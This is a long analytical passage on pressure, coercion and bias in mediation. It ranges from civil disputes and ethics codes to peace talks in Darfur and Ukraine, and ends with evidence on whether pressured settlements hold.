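The association's Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, comes closer to mediation. It gives one party a confidential, non-binding prediction of how an arbitration would end, partly to help that party decide whether to settle. An evaluative mediator makes similar predictions, but she may have heard the homeowner's side, while the simulator has only one party's submissions. A contractor who uses it may become overconfident and therefore harder to move.

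The American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a tool that drafts the contract people sign before a mediation, but a human mediator still runs the session. Duncan and colleagues describe the same division of work in online mediation generally, with software handling administrative jobs such as summarising each side's submissions. They also report that insurers increasingly use AI to settle simple claims without a human adjuster, but this software acts on the insurer's behalf.

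They regard summaries for mediators as largely uncontroversial, and most probably are. But a summary also determines which story the mediator hears first, so it can give one side the advantage of speaking first before the session starts.

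## Leverage: pressure on the weaker side in peace mediation

A mediator in a civil case can warn the contractor about the cost of a trial, but she can't raise it. A government that mediates in a war often has leverage, which is the ability to reward or punish a party for its answer. It may, for example, be arming one side or imposing sanctions on the other. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, studied eight cases of mediation by governments and international organisations. They concluded that the parties accept a mediator because it can get them an attractive outcome, whether or not it is impartial.

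### Three roles for a mediator

Zartman and Touval described three roles a mediator can play. A communicator carries messages between enemies who dare not contact each other. A formulator also thinks of terms the parties could not have found themselves. In the talks over white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, for example, Britain's Lord Carrington conveyed the idea of combining the constitution that the white side wanted with the free election that the guerrillas wanted. A manipulator uses its own resources to move the parties into an agreement, sometimes one it prefers.

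Communicators and formulators change what the parties believe, whereas a manipulator can change what happens to them if they refuse. Zartman and Touval give examples of several methods:

- aid, as when Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, offered economic help to white settlers in Rhodesia
- arms, as when the United States delayed military deliveries to Israel in 1975 after talks over the Sinai broke down
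- diplomatic support, as when the Soviet Union threatened to withdraw some of its backing for India in the Security Council
- a threat to leave, as when the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin threatened to call off his mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966

They thought these tools mattered less than the parties' own need for a way out, which a mediator can draw attention to but cannot create. In all eight cases, the mediators were in a weaker position because they had staked their reputations on a settlement while the parties clung to the conflict. A party that knows the mediator badly wants a deal can demand something in return for agreeing, which gives the mediator a reason to accommodate whichever side cares less about ending the fighting.

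### Why the dependent party gets the pressure

Suppose the mediator were also the contractor's lender. If she threatened to call in the loan, the contractor's limit might fall from $21,000 to $18,000, because refusing a deal could now mean bankruptcy. She would have no similar threat to make against the homeowner, who banks elsewhere. The contractor would be much easier to move, even though the bill and the two personalities had not changed.

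Zartman and Touval argue that a mediator can press a party harder the more ties it has with that party and the more it supplies that the party values. The party with the most ties is often the mediator's ally. That ally may be strong, like Israel in 1975, which still held most of the Sinai. When the ally is weak, it is hard to tell whether the mediator is pressing it because it is weak or because it is dependent, since a country that cannot fight alone needs a supplier.

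A party that depends on a mediator does not always give in to pressure, though. Zartman and Touval warn that threats cause resentment, and that a party may decide it can do without whatever the mediator is withholding. A weak party may also be unable to concede. American mediation over Namibia stalled for a long time because it required Cuban troops to leave Angola, and the Angolan government was not strong enough at home to agree. Zartman and Touval thought parties compromised best when they were strong enough to defend the deal against their own opponents.

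### What the data show about pressure and bias

*Mediating International Conflicts* (Bercovitch and Lee, 2003) examined 1,583 mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995, counting an attempt as successful if it produced a ceasefire, a partial settlement or a full one. "Directive" strategies, such as proposing terms, promising resources and issuing ultimatums, were generally more effective than less forceful ones. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn, Biswas and Wilkenfeld, 2006) found a similar result in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Of the three roles, manipulation was most strongly associated with formal agreements, but facilitation, the paper's name for the communicator's role, did most for a lasting reduction in tension.

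Leverage therefore has a better record of producing agreements in peace mediation than pressing has in civil cases. But peace mediators also choose where to use it, so the results may partly reflect which conflicts they took on. Neither study's outcomes include who made the concessions, so they don't show that the pressure fell on the weaker side.

Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator is best placed to persuade a party to concede when she is biased in its favor. In his model, neither side knows how willing the other is to fight. Suppose a mediator tells the contractor that the homeowner will walk out at any price above $21,500. If all she wants is a deal, she would say this whether or not it was true, so the contractor should ignore it. A mediator on the contractor's side would dislike an unnecessary concession, so she would say it only if she believed it,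 and the contractor would have reason to believe her.

Maoz and Terris (2006), in *Credibility and Strategy in International Mediation*, also centre their model on credibility, which they define as how far the parties believe the mediator's statements, threats and promises, and believe it can deliver the agreement. They predicted that a party accepts offers more readily from a mediator it finds credible, and evidence from mediation efforts between 1945 and 1995 generally supported this. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, adds that a biased mediator is helpful on the assumption that it will bring the side it favours into an agreement. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 partly because it thought Moscow was close enough to India to secure India's agreement to a deal. India was the larger power, so for Moscow, pressing a friend meant pressing the stronger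 side.

In *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), Isak Svensson compared the terms of peace agreements reached under neutral and biased mediators, using data on civil wars from 1989 to 2004. He argued that neutral mediators, who mainly want the war to end, have an incentive to hurry an agreement even if its quality suffers, while biased ones try to protect the side they favor. A mediator whom a court judges by her settlement rate has much the same incentive to hurry. Biased mediation was more likely to produce agreements with power sharing, security guarantees and similar provisions, but biased mediators may also choose wars in which such provisions are easier to obtain.

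### Darfur, 2006

In 2003, rebels in Darfur, western Sudan, took up arms against a government that had long neglected the region. The government and its allied militia, the Janjaweed, responded by destroying many villages. *No Ownership, No Peace* (Nathan, 2006) gives an estimate of 350,000 dead by 2006. The African Union ran peace talks in Abuja, Nigeria, with support from the UN, Britain and the United States. Nathan worked on the mediation team until March 2006, and Alex de Waal, an adviser to the chief mediator, stayed after everyone else had left.

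The government faced three rebel groups: two rival factions of the Sudan Liberation Movement, led by Minni Minawi and Abdel Wahid al-Nur, and the smaller Justice and Equality Movement. Minawi had the stronger army, but his fighters came mainly from an ethnic group that made up about 8% of Darfur's population. Abdel Wahid drew most of his support from the Fur, the region's largest ethnic group.

The mediators were themselves under pressure to produce an agreement. Donors paid for the talks in arrears and repeatedly warned that the money could stop without a quick deal. The UN Security Council set a deadline of 31 December 2005 and, after several others had passed, endorsed a final one of 30 April 2006. According to Nathan, the parties ignored the deadlines until the end, but the mediators couldn't. They stopped planning more than a few weeks ahead and did not properly carry out the training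 the rebels had asked for.

On 25 April the mediators presented an 86-page agreement in English and gave the parties five days to accept or reject it. The Arabic version, which most of the rebel negotiators needed, was not ready until 28 April and contained significant mistranslations. The rebels asked for three weeks to study the text and rejected it when the mediators refused. The government said it would sign despite its reservations, so the pressure in the last few days fell mainly on the rebels.

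Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, the US deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, and the British minister Hilary Benn led the final push. They and other officials offered the rebels guarantees and amendments, and threatened them with sanctions. They pressed Minawi particularly hard because he had the largest fighting force. He learned that if he refused, he might be added to the list of Sudanese individuals under UN sanctions. He signed on 5 May.

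The next day Minawi told de Waal, "I calculated the balance of forces and I knew I had to sign" (*‘I will not sign’*, 2006). But the Americans had also courted him by sending observers to the conference at which he had himself elected chairman and by routinely calling his faction the largest. De Waal thinks Minawi calculated that he could have a large role only if he signed. If so, Minawi was responding to recognition as well as to threats.

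Abdel Wahid's forces were weaker than Minawi's, and his people were under attack by the government, the Janjaweed and Minawi. Nathan thought Abdel Wahid was the only leader who keenly wanted a settlement. The suspicion about mediators would suggest he was the easiest to move, but he refused to sign even though the same officials bullied and cajoled him.

A week after the signing, Abdel Wahid put his remaining demands in writing. He wanted his troops to help monitor the disarmament of the Janjaweed, $100 million for war victims on top of the $30 million on offer, and one more minister in each of Darfur's three state governments. The government gave an evasive answer, and the Americans insisted that nobody could change a word of the agreement. These concessions might not have been enough, because he had also asked for foreign troops to guarantee the agreement, as in Bosnia. Leading members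 of his movement told de Waal that an adviser had promised to get him troops from America, and even a weak party has good reason to hold out if it expects to be rescued.

Outsiders had leverage over the stronger side too. The United States had indicated that it would lift sanctions on Sudan and help with its debts, but could not do so while the war in Darfur continued. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, credits this incentive and the existing sanctions with getting the government to sign. But the agreement left the government in control until elections in 2009, with the ruling party keeping a small majority in each state legislature and two of the three governorships.

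The agreement didn't bring peace. People in Darfur's camps demonstrated against it, mostly without having seen the text, because Abdel Wahid had not signed. Minawi and the government formed a military alliance and attacked communities that supported Abdel Wahid. Several groups that had refused to sign formed a new front, and by mid-September the government had launched a major offensive against the remaining rebels.

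Nathan and de Waal disagree about what more time would have achieved. In *Darfur peace agreement*, de Waal writes that many on the team believed another month or six weeks could have brought Abdel Wahid into the agreement. Yet de Waal himself spent another month mediating between Abdel Wahid and the government, and he blames Abdel Wahid's erratic behaviour for the failure. Nathan doubts that any of the parties was ready to make the concessions a settlement needed. Either way, the deadline led to one more signature but not to the support of the people whose consent the agreement needed most.

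### Ukraine and Russia since 2025

The United States has mediated between Ukraine and Russia since early 2025, while supplying Ukraine with intelligence and weapons. It can hurt Ukraine within days by withholding them. Its leverage over Russia consists mostly of sanctions, which work more slowly.

The Trump administration first used its leverage over Ukraine in March 2025. Fakti.bg's *Trump's envoys* recounts that the administration paused intelligence sharing after relations with Kyiv had deteriorated. It resumed both intelligence sharing and military aid on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia where Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Russia did not accept the proposal. That November, Trump gave Ukraine until Thanksgiving to agree to a plan that required it to withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held, but he then dropped the deadline.

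The United States also put pressure on Russia in 2025. In August it added a 25% tariff on goods from India because India was buying Russian oil. On 22 October it imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Neither step got Russia to drop its demand for the rest of Donetsk.

After a long pause in the talks caused by the war in Iran, the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner visited Ukraine and Russia in early September 2026. The visits achieved little, according to Zadorozhnyy (2026) in *Ukraine, Russia are done with Steve Witkoff. Trump sees no problem*. Moscow agreed in principle to three-way talks in early October, then backed out, citing Ukrainian airstrikes on the day of Russia's parliamentary elections.

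Kyiv Independent's *Trump's Ukraine negotiators face bipartisan pushback during closed-door Senate briefing* (2026) cites sources who said Washington had threatened to cut intelligence and weapons deliveries if Ukraine kept hitting Russian oil refineries. On 18 October, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the United States had restored intelligence on Russian missile launches after an interruption. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio attributed the interruption to a software problem, and UNN's *Witkoff and Kushner sparked outrage among U.S. senators* (2026) reports that he and Trump denied any pause. Nobody has shown publicly that the interruption was deliberate. If the reported threat was real, though, even an accidental interruption could have made it more convincing.

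In November the envoys began pushing for a deal by early January, before a new Democratic Congress takes over. Digi24's *Trump insistă asupra unui acord de pace cu Ucraina până în ianuarie*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, says Ukrainian officials saw late deliveries of Patriot anti-aircraft missiles and limits on the Starshield satellite system as deliberate pressure. It also says the United States had not pressed Ukraine for specific concessions to Russia.

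Kyiv Independent's *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out* (2026) reports that the envoys used a different argument with Moscow, saying that the new Congress would be tougher on Russia, so the terms available now might not last. They were also exploring a security agreement between Russia and Europe that the Kremlin could present as a victory. UNIAN's *Trump's Special Representative Revealed Details of Negotiations to End the War* mentions a gradual easing of sanctions as another possible incentive. The warning seems to have helped bring Russia back to three-way talks on 10–11 November, but Russia did not soften its territorial demands there.

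A deadline puts pressure on whichever side expects to do worse after it. If the envoys are right about Congress, that side is Russia, and Ukraine would gain by waiting. But Ukraine has to get through a winter of attacks on its power supply with too few interceptors, and it depends on the mediator for help in the meantime. One European official told the Financial Times that the Americans were in a hurry and Putin was not.

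By 2 December there was still no agreement. *Jared Kushner blasted for taking nearly 2 years to brief senate* (Curran, 2026) reports that Zelensky said on 30 November that there were now more specifics on security guarantees. So the United States was offering Ukraine something as well as pressing it. On 1 December the envoys briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where Witkoff said intelligence sharing had not stopped since November 2025. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, argued that progress required more pressure on Moscow.

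In the reports from autumn 2026, Ukraine faces most of the threats to withhold help, while Russia gets most of the new inducements. We would expect this from a mediator that presses the side that depends on it. But much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials with an interest in how the talks look, and there are other explanations. One senior Ukrainian official, for example, thinks Trump simply likes Putin. Ukraine has also yielded less than its dependence would suggest, since Zelensky has repeatedly refused to give up territory that Ukraine controls.

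### Peace on the stronger side's terms

The realist defence of pressing the weaker side takes the balance of power as given. It holds that the stronger side will not move, so the weaker one must choose between an imperfect peace and a war that will kill more of its people. On 4 May 2006, de Waal made much the same argument in *Darfur talks* (2006) when he urged the leaders in Abuja to sign. He called the agreement workable and wrote that few doubted the government's alternative was a large-scale offensive.

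Only one rebel leader signed, and the offensive came anyway. An imperfect peace saves lives only if it stops the fighting, and de Waal later acknowledged that a bad deal can make things worse. The stronger side will also sometimes move. The Sudanese government signed because it wanted sanctions lifted, although it might not have accepted terms that threatened its hold on power.

Critics reply that such a peace rewards force. The New Republic's *Why Abuja Won't Save Darfur* (2006) argued that the rebels did not believe in the agreement, only in the consequences of not signing it. If mediators base the terms on battlefield gains, each side has a reason to seize more land before the talks. But concessions to the weaker side can also reward force. The Sudanese government's chief negotiator warned that if rebels won through negotiation what they couldn't win by fighting, others would start their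 own rebellions.

In Ukraine, the critics' reply is stronger against some peace terms than others. A ceasefire along the present front line, which Ukraine considers an acceptable basis for talks, would roughly reflect what each army holds. Russia also wants the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that its troops have failed to capture. Honeyman's defence of mediators, that they only recognise an existing difference in power, could justify a ceasefire along the front line but not giving Russia the extra land.

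Russian officials say they will take that land by force if they don't get it in a deal. If they are right, Ukraine might save many lives by giving it up now. But Rubio has repeatedly said that Russia is unlikely to capture it soon. A mediator who wants a signature by January has a reason to tell Ukraine that the Russians are right, whatever the mediator believes.

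## Coercion: what the ethics rules forbid and how they are enforced

The mediator between the contractor and the homeowner usually has to follow a professional code that forbids her to coerce either of them into a deal. Governments that mediate in wars have no such code. Most of the pressure that researchers have recorded is milder than outright coercion, so whether a code forbids it depends on how broadly the code defines coercion.

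### Four ways to lower the contractor's limit

Suppose the contractor's $21,000 limit comes from a 70% chance of winning $30,000 at trial, ignoring legal costs and the need for cash.

Persuasion means giving someone honest reasons that bear on their choice. If the mediator believes the chance is only 60%, explains why and convinces the contractor, the limit falls to $18,000. This weakens the contractor's bargaining position, but the contractor may be better informed. The mediator's opinion is also a warning, which tells someone about a bad consequence that the speaker does not control.

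Manipulation means getting someone's agreement by misleading them, or by exploiting a moment when they can't think clearly. Suppose the mediator believes the contractor has a 70% chance of winning but says it is 40%. The lowest amount the contractor would accept falls to $12,000, so the contractor might take the homeowner's opening offer of $20,000. But the contractor might also have taken that offer after hearing an honest estimate of 60%. The settlements would look identical, and only the mediator would know whether she had lied.

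Coercion means threatening someone with a harm that the speaker has no right to inflict, so that refusing stops being a reasonable option. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick identified threats by comparing what someone proposes with the normal and morally expected course of events. Normally, the contractor can refuse a deal and go before a judge who knows nothing about the session. A mediator who threatens to tell the judge that the contractor wrecked the talks takes that option away. If the contractor thinks an annoyed judge would cut the chance of winning to 50%, the contractor's limit is now $15,000.

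A session that runs past midnight is harder to classify. It is manipulation if the mediator is counting on the contractor being too tired to argue, and coercion if she won't let the contractor leave. It may be neither if both sides asked to continue because a deal was close.

### What the codes forbid

The main American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), adopted by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. Its first standard, self-determination, requires a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" and free and informed choices about both process and outcome. The contractor may therefore leave at any stage. A mediator must not undermine these choices for reasons such as higher settlement rates, ego, larger fees or pressure from court staff. The *Model Standards* concede that no mediator can personally ensure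 that a party has chosen freely.

The second standard is impartiality, meaning freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. Mediators should not treat people differently because of their background, their values or their "performance at a mediation". The Model Standards use "shall" for the general duty of impartiality but "should" for the clause about performance. "Shall" marks a duty, while "should" marks something highly desirable that a mediator may depart from for very strong reasons.

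Mediators also should not accept a fee that depends on the result, although this clause does not cover the reward of future referrals.

Florida's rules for court mediators are more explicit. *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (Stevenson, 2001), an appeal court opinion, quotes a ban on conduct that would "coerce or improperly influence" a party. The rules also barred mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact and from offering an opinion on how the court would resolve the case. *Mediator misconduct* (Jax Daily Record, 2003) lists another rule against prolonging a session when a party wants to stop.

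| What the mediator does | Kind of influence | Model Standards | Florida's rules, 2001–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a frank view of the odds | Persuasion | No ban, if she is qualified and respects the other standards | Forbidden if she predicts how the court will rule |
| Exaggerates the risk of losing | Manipulation | Forbidden if she knowingly misrepresents a material fact | Forbidden on the same condition |
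| Keeps the session going past midnight | Usually manipulation | No limit on hours, but a party may leave | Forbidden if a party wants to stop |
| Threatens to report the contractor to the judge | Coercion | Forbidden, and she should not tell outsiders how parties behaved | Forbidden |

The rule on late sessions protects only people who speak up, such as a homeowner who demands to go home. A contractor who is too polite to object gets no benefit from it.

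Lawyers who mediate must also follow the rules for lawyers. An American Bar Association opinion of October 2025, summarised in Indisputably's *ABA Issues Formal Opinion*, bars them from making statements they know to be false, or giving credence to such statements by others, including statements about a party's bottom line. If the homeowner has admitted in caucus that $27,000 would be acceptable, a lawyer-mediator can't tell the contractor that $22,000 is the most the homeowner will pay. She can't reveal the $27,000 without the homeowner's consent either, so she has to avoid the subject. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that lawyers may puff when they bargain for a client but not when they mediate, because the parties rely on a mediator's neutrality. However, the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*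 points out that not every mediator is a lawyer.

Many of these codes have little legal force. The Model Standards are not law unless a court or regulator adopts them, and California's rules for court mediators state that they are not a basis for challenging a settlement. American Arbitration Association's *Mediation Standards of Conduct*, a column from May 2026, concludes that such codes may lack effective enforcement.

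According to the same column, a joint committee is reviewing the Model Standards. Best (2026), a mediator who sent comments on them, wants an explicit rule against using time or fatigue to get a settlement. By Best's account, mediators talk openly at conferences about stretching a case over a whole day until the parties want to be done. This is one practitioner's account, but it fits the concern about late sessions. The 2005 text does not address the practice directly.

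Other bodies have been revising their rules. AFCC's *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* describes new family standards that were due before the American Bar Association's House of Delegates in February 2026. Utah's courts proposed applying their ethics code to the facilitators on the state's online small claims platform in *Rules of Court-Annexed Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2026).

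The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty in force since 2020, helps businesses enforce mediated settlements of cross-border commercial disputes. Under Article 5, a court may refuse to enforce a settlement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards or hid circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about her impartiality or independence. Either ground applies only if the party resisting enforcement would not otherwise have agreed. The treaty excludes family, employment and consumer disputes, so it would help neither Ruth nor the contractor.

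### The Valchines' divorce

The best-known test of Florida's rules began when a court ordered Kalliope and David Valchine to mediate their divorce in August 1999. Each had a lawyer, and Kalliope also brought her brother. After seven or eight hours, mostly in separate rooms, they signed a 23-page agreement covering alimony, bank accounts, pensions and the embryos they had frozen during fertility treatment. Kalliope had wanted to keep the embryos, but the agreement records that she "reluctantly agreed" to let David dispose of them.

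A month later she asked the court to set the agreement aside. She testified that the mediator had told her the judge would never give her the embryos. He had also said that David's pensions were worth only about $200 a month and that fighting for them would cost at least $70,000, though neither she nor the mediator knew their present value. He threw papers on the table and said he gave up. He threatened to tell the judge that the talks had failed because of her, and told her she could sign and still object to particular terms later. Near the end, he gave everyone five minutes to finish because his daughter was leaving for law school. Kalliope calculated that the agreement left her about $34,000 short, not counting the pensions.

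Florida's ordinary contract law would not have helped her, because coercion by an outsider does not usually undo a contract between two other people, and the courts accepted that David and his lawyer had no part in any misconduct. Stevenson made an exception for court-ordered mediation, reasoning that the mediator acts as the court's agent. A judge could therefore refuse to enforce an agreement if the mediator had substantially violated the rules and the violation had led to the settlement.

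The appeal court had not decided whether Kalliope's account was true, so it sent the case back to the trial court, which found no misconduct, duress or coercion. The appeal court affirmed that finding in 2006 (Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, *Vitakis v. Valchine*). Tetunic (2017) reports in *The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker* that a court later enforced the clause about the embryos.

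But Florida's disciplinary board for mediators reprimanded the mediator in 2006 for giving his opinion of how the court would rule. It was also concerned about the length of the session and the lack of breaks. The two decisions are hard to reconcile fully, because the trial court found no misconduct. But the board had an easier question, because it had to decide whether the mediator had broken a rule about predictions, while Kalliope also had to prove that his conduct had produced the agreement.

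We can't tell from the case whether the mediator pressed Kalliope because she was easier to move. The opinion contains nothing about how hard he pressed David, and she seems to have been the one holding out on the embryos.

### Why pressured agreements survive in court

Tetunic, who once chaired Florida's advisory committee on mediator ethics, writes that parties rarely succeed in setting aside an agreement because of a mediator's misconduct. She draws on *Disputing Irony* (2006), a survey by Coben and Peter Thompson of American litigation about mediation. Cases about enforcing mediated agreements tended to involve ordinary contract issues such as fraud and mistake, so judges usually ask whether the parties made a binding contract and seldom whether each chose freely.

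Contract law tolerates a fair amount of pressure in bargaining. This makes sense when the pressure comes from an opponent, since a contractor expects a homeowner to push for a low price. But the contractor is less likely to be on guard against a mediator who has offered to help.

In *Allen v. Leal* (1998), a couple whose son had been killed by a police officer said a mediator forced them to settle their civil rights claim. According to their lawyer, the mediator told them about forty times that they had no chance and that the case would destroy their family. When they objected to the written agreement, the mediator harangued them for another hour and a half. The head of a local mediators' association said that "a little bullying is really just part of how mediation works". The federal judge was perplexed that the couple would sign without being certain the settlement was right, and criticised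 them for attacking it. A state court then held that the settlement was a valid contract.

A judge who treats a signature as strong evidence of free choice will miss some people who had no free choice, because everyone who challenges a signed agreement has signed it. A lawyer's presence makes a challenge harder still. In 2002 a federal appeal court held that a party whose lawyer was present could not rely on a mediator's prediction about the value of a claim if the prediction depended on a fact they could easily check. In a Florida case, a woman said the mediator would not let her take the agreement home to study over the weekend. The trial court set the agreement aside, but the appeal court reversed in 2013, partly because she had a capable lawyer.

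One failed claim concerned a mediator's settlement rate. In a 1999 Washington case, a woman said the mediator had told her she would ruin his record if she didn't sign. The court found that she had offered no evidence of coercion.

The successful challenges that Tetunic describes relied on more definite grounds than pressure. In Tennessee, a man posing as a court-connected mediator persuaded a mother to dismiss her lawyer and accept $8,750 in unpaid child support. He was a friend of the father, and the court set the agreement aside for fraud. In New York, an employee got out of an age discrimination settlement because federal law entitled him to a reasonable time to consider it. He had complained that the mediator said the offer would expire when the session ended, but he did not have to prove that this was coercion.

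Confidentiality can keep the evidence out of court. Most states restrict what anyone can later reveal about a mediation, so that parties can speak candidly. California's courts have refused to create exceptions to the state's very broad law, even for clients who say their own lawyers mishandled a mediation. In a Wisconsin bankruptcy case, a deaf man without a lawyer said the Archdiocese of Milwaukee had misled him into settling his sexual abuse claim. He lost in 2014 because he could not use what people had said in the mediation.

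The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen jurisdictions had adopted by the time of Tetunic's article, makes an exception for people who want to undo a mediated contract. But the mediator can refuse to testify. If she pressed the contractor in caucus with nobody else present, the contractor's word might be the only evidence.

A party can also complain to a disciplinary body. Resolution Systems Institute's *Mediator Ethical Breaches Implications for Public Policy* summarises Sharon Press's study of 77 complaints against mediators between 2000 and 2009, apparently in Florida. Only four reached a formal hearing, and eleven others ended with sanctions that the mediators accepted.

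These numbers are very small for a decade, but they are poor evidence of how often mediators coerce people, because many parties may not know they can complain, and someone who gives in easily in mediation may also be slow to file a grievance. The Florida Supreme Court's *In Re* (2016) mentions an increasing number of grievances. Tetunic thinks the increase could reflect more mediation, more awareness of the rules or more pressure.

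### How much freedom self-determination requires

Welsh (2001), in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*, argues that courts have weakened the principle of self-determination. Many early advocates of modern mediation expected the parties to talk to each other directly, choose their own standards for a fair deal and come up with options. Welsh writes that lawyers have taken over much of this in court programmes, and that the parties are more like consumers choosing from what the lawyers have prepared.

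The parties still have the final decision, but Welsh doubted that courts would protect even that. Judges also push people to settle when they run settlement conferences, and other courts had generally found coercion only when a judge made outright threats or imposed sanctions. Welsh expected courts to be as lenient with mediators. *Valchine*, decided the same year, went somewhat against her prediction, because Stevenson accepted that other improper tactics could be enough. Later cases have mostly supported her prediction.

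On the narrow view, only the threat to report the contractor is clearly wrong. On the older view, even giving a frank opinion of the odds may be improper if the contractor sits in silence while a lawyer and the mediator agree on a number.

Welsh accepts frank opinions in principle because they can help people make informed decisions. Defenders of evaluative mediation also argue that parties often want mediators to push them. A claimant who turns down a good offer because they badly overestimate their chances is not making an informed choice. The engineer who refused to negotiate below $30 million and then lost at trial might have been grateful for a blunter mediator. Parties often choose mediators for their ability to value a claim, many have lawyers who can contradict a bad prediction, and any party can refuse to settle. Hawaii's Supreme Court made a related argument about judges in 1998,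 when it held that barring them from assessing a case on the eve of trial would make their role in settlement meaningless.

This defence works well for two companies with good lawyers. It is weaker for a contractor who has no lawyer, or whose lawyer also wants to finish quickly. Tetunic warns that people are especially vulnerable to a mediator's pressure when their own lawyer is eager to settle. Kalliope Valchine and the parents in *Allen v. Leal* all had lawyers, and still said mediators had forced them to sign.

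Welsh's main remedy is to make mediated agreements binding only after a three-day cooling-off period that the parties could not waive. The contractor could sleep, ask a lawyer whether the chance of winning was really 40%, and withdraw if it was not. If a mediator wore people down, more of her agreements would collapse, so she would have a reason to stop even if she cared only about her settlement rate. The period would do less for someone who feared a report to the judge or urgently needed the money. The homeowner could also use it to threaten to withdraw unless the contractor took another $500 off the price.

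Tetunic notes that Welsh also suggests courts look for undue influence instead of coercion. Undue influence is a legal doctrine about people who abuse a position of trust, and Welsh thinks parties place similar trust in a mediator. A court could then consider subtler pressure, without requiring a threat.

### Mild pressure on one side

Suppose the mediator asks the contractor ten honest questions about weaknesses in the claim and the homeowner two about weaknesses in the defence. She threatens or lies to nobody, and she finishes by six. If the contractor then settles for $22,000, the mediator has not coerced either party.

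The impartiality standard comes closest to covering it. If the mediator questions the contractor more because the contractor keeps giving way, she is arguably responding to "performance at a mediation". But she can reply that the claim had more weaknesses, and the Model Standards don't require her to ask each side the same number of questions. The American Arbitration Association says a mediator's proposal can be neutral without being at the midpoint, if she presents it as a realistic resolution that both sides may accept. By that test she could have proposed $22,000 herself, although it gives the homeowner five sixths of the range between their limits.

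Minnesota and Virginia have unusually strong laws against mediator partiality. As Tetunic describes them, courts must set aside or rewrite a mediated agreement if the mediator's evident partiality prejudiced a party's rights. Under these laws, the contractor would have to show evident partiality without having seen what happened in the homeowner's caucus, and explain how $22,000 was prejudicial when it was $1,000 better than the contractor's own limit.

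A British draft code is broader but vaguer. New Law Journal's *Professional code of conduct for mediators under consultation* (2026) reports that the Civil Mediation Council chose to set out principles and outcomes instead of detailed steps. Mondaq's *Civil Mediation Council consults on draft code of professional practice for mediators* says one aim is a balanced environment in which people can make fully informed decisions. Asking one side ten questions and the other two might not be balanced, but whoever heard the complaint would have no more specific rule to help them decide.

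A mediator who tries to correct the imbalance also takes a risk. The American Arbitration Association column gives the example of a well-meaning mediator who protects a less powerful party and may break a professional code by failing to appear impartial. The homeowner may complain on hearing that the mediator advised the contractor to slow down, but has no reason to object if she keeps questioning the contractor in caucus. The contractor cannot compare that questioning with how she treats the homeowner.

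## Durability: whether settlements reached under pressure hold

If the contractor settles for $22,000 after an afternoon of one-sided questioning, a court is unlikely to undo the agreement, but it could still fail later. The last premise in the argument about mediators is that the pliable party ends up worse off or the agreement fails. A mediator judged by her settlement rate has little reason to worry about either outcome, because her case counts as settled once both sides sign.

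Researchers have measured what happens next in four main ways:

- compliance, meaning whether people do what they promised
- return to court, often because someone wants a judge to enforce the agreement
- later satisfaction, meaning what people think of the outcome months afterwards
- renewed conflict, such as a new quarrel between neighbours or a new war

These measures can conflict. The homeowner might pay on time and the contractor might never go to court, yet the contractor could still feel cheated a year later and refuse to come back when another tile cracks.

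Compliance is a particularly poor measure of how the pliable party fared. In a dispute about money, usually only the payer has anything left to do after settling. If the mediator talks the contractor down to $22,000, the homeowner, who was willing to pay $27,000, should pay gladly. Pressing a claimant may therefore improve compliance. Pressing a payer may not reduce it much, since people who give in easily to a mediator may also pay without a fuss. Ruth would probably keep every term of her agreement with Karl because she is afraid of him.

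### When pressed cases were harder from the start

Comparing pressed agreements with unpressed ones can also mislead. Suppose a mediator settles 50 calm disputes and 50 bitter ones. The parties break 10% of the calm agreements and 40% of the bitter ones, whether or not she presses them. She presses in 10 of the calm cases and 40 of the bitter ones. The parties will break 34% of the agreements she pressed for and 16% of the others. Pressing seems to more than double the failure rate, though in this invented example it has no effect.

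Researchers can also underestimate the harm pressure does, because they can only follow up agreements that people signed. If pressure makes the angriest people walk out, those who remain may be unusually willing to keep their word.

Randomly assigning cases to mediation or court shows whether mediated agreements last longer than judgments. It does not show whether pressing a party makes those agreements last longer, because the mediator still decides whom to press.

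### Small claims in Maine

McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, followed contested cases in six Maine courts, where claims were capped at $800. They interviewed the parties about four to eight weeks after the hearing. If the defendant had not yet paid in full, they followed up by telephone six to eighteen months after the hearing. The table covers the 316 cases in which the defendant owed something.

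| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated agreement | 114 | 81% | 7% |
| Agreement the parties negotiated themselves | 29 | 48% | 14% |
| Judgment after mediation failed | 36 | 61% | 25% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 45% | 35% |

Defendants were almost twice as likely to pay in full after mediation as after going straight to a judge. Judges often gave the parties no choice about mediating, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because more reliable people chose mediation. Among defendants with mediated agreements, 82% paid in full where the parties felt they had chosen mediation and 78% where they felt the court had imposed it, a difference small enough to be chance.

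Some of the advantage came from the terms. More than a third of the mediated and negotiated settlements had the defendant pay the same day, compared with 9% of judgments. In fourteen cases the plaintiff also had to do something, such as repair a faulty swimming pool, and all fourteen defendants complied fully. But agreements still did better than judgments after McEwen and Maiman accounted for the terms and the defendant's income, so they concluded that people feel more bound by a promise than by an order.

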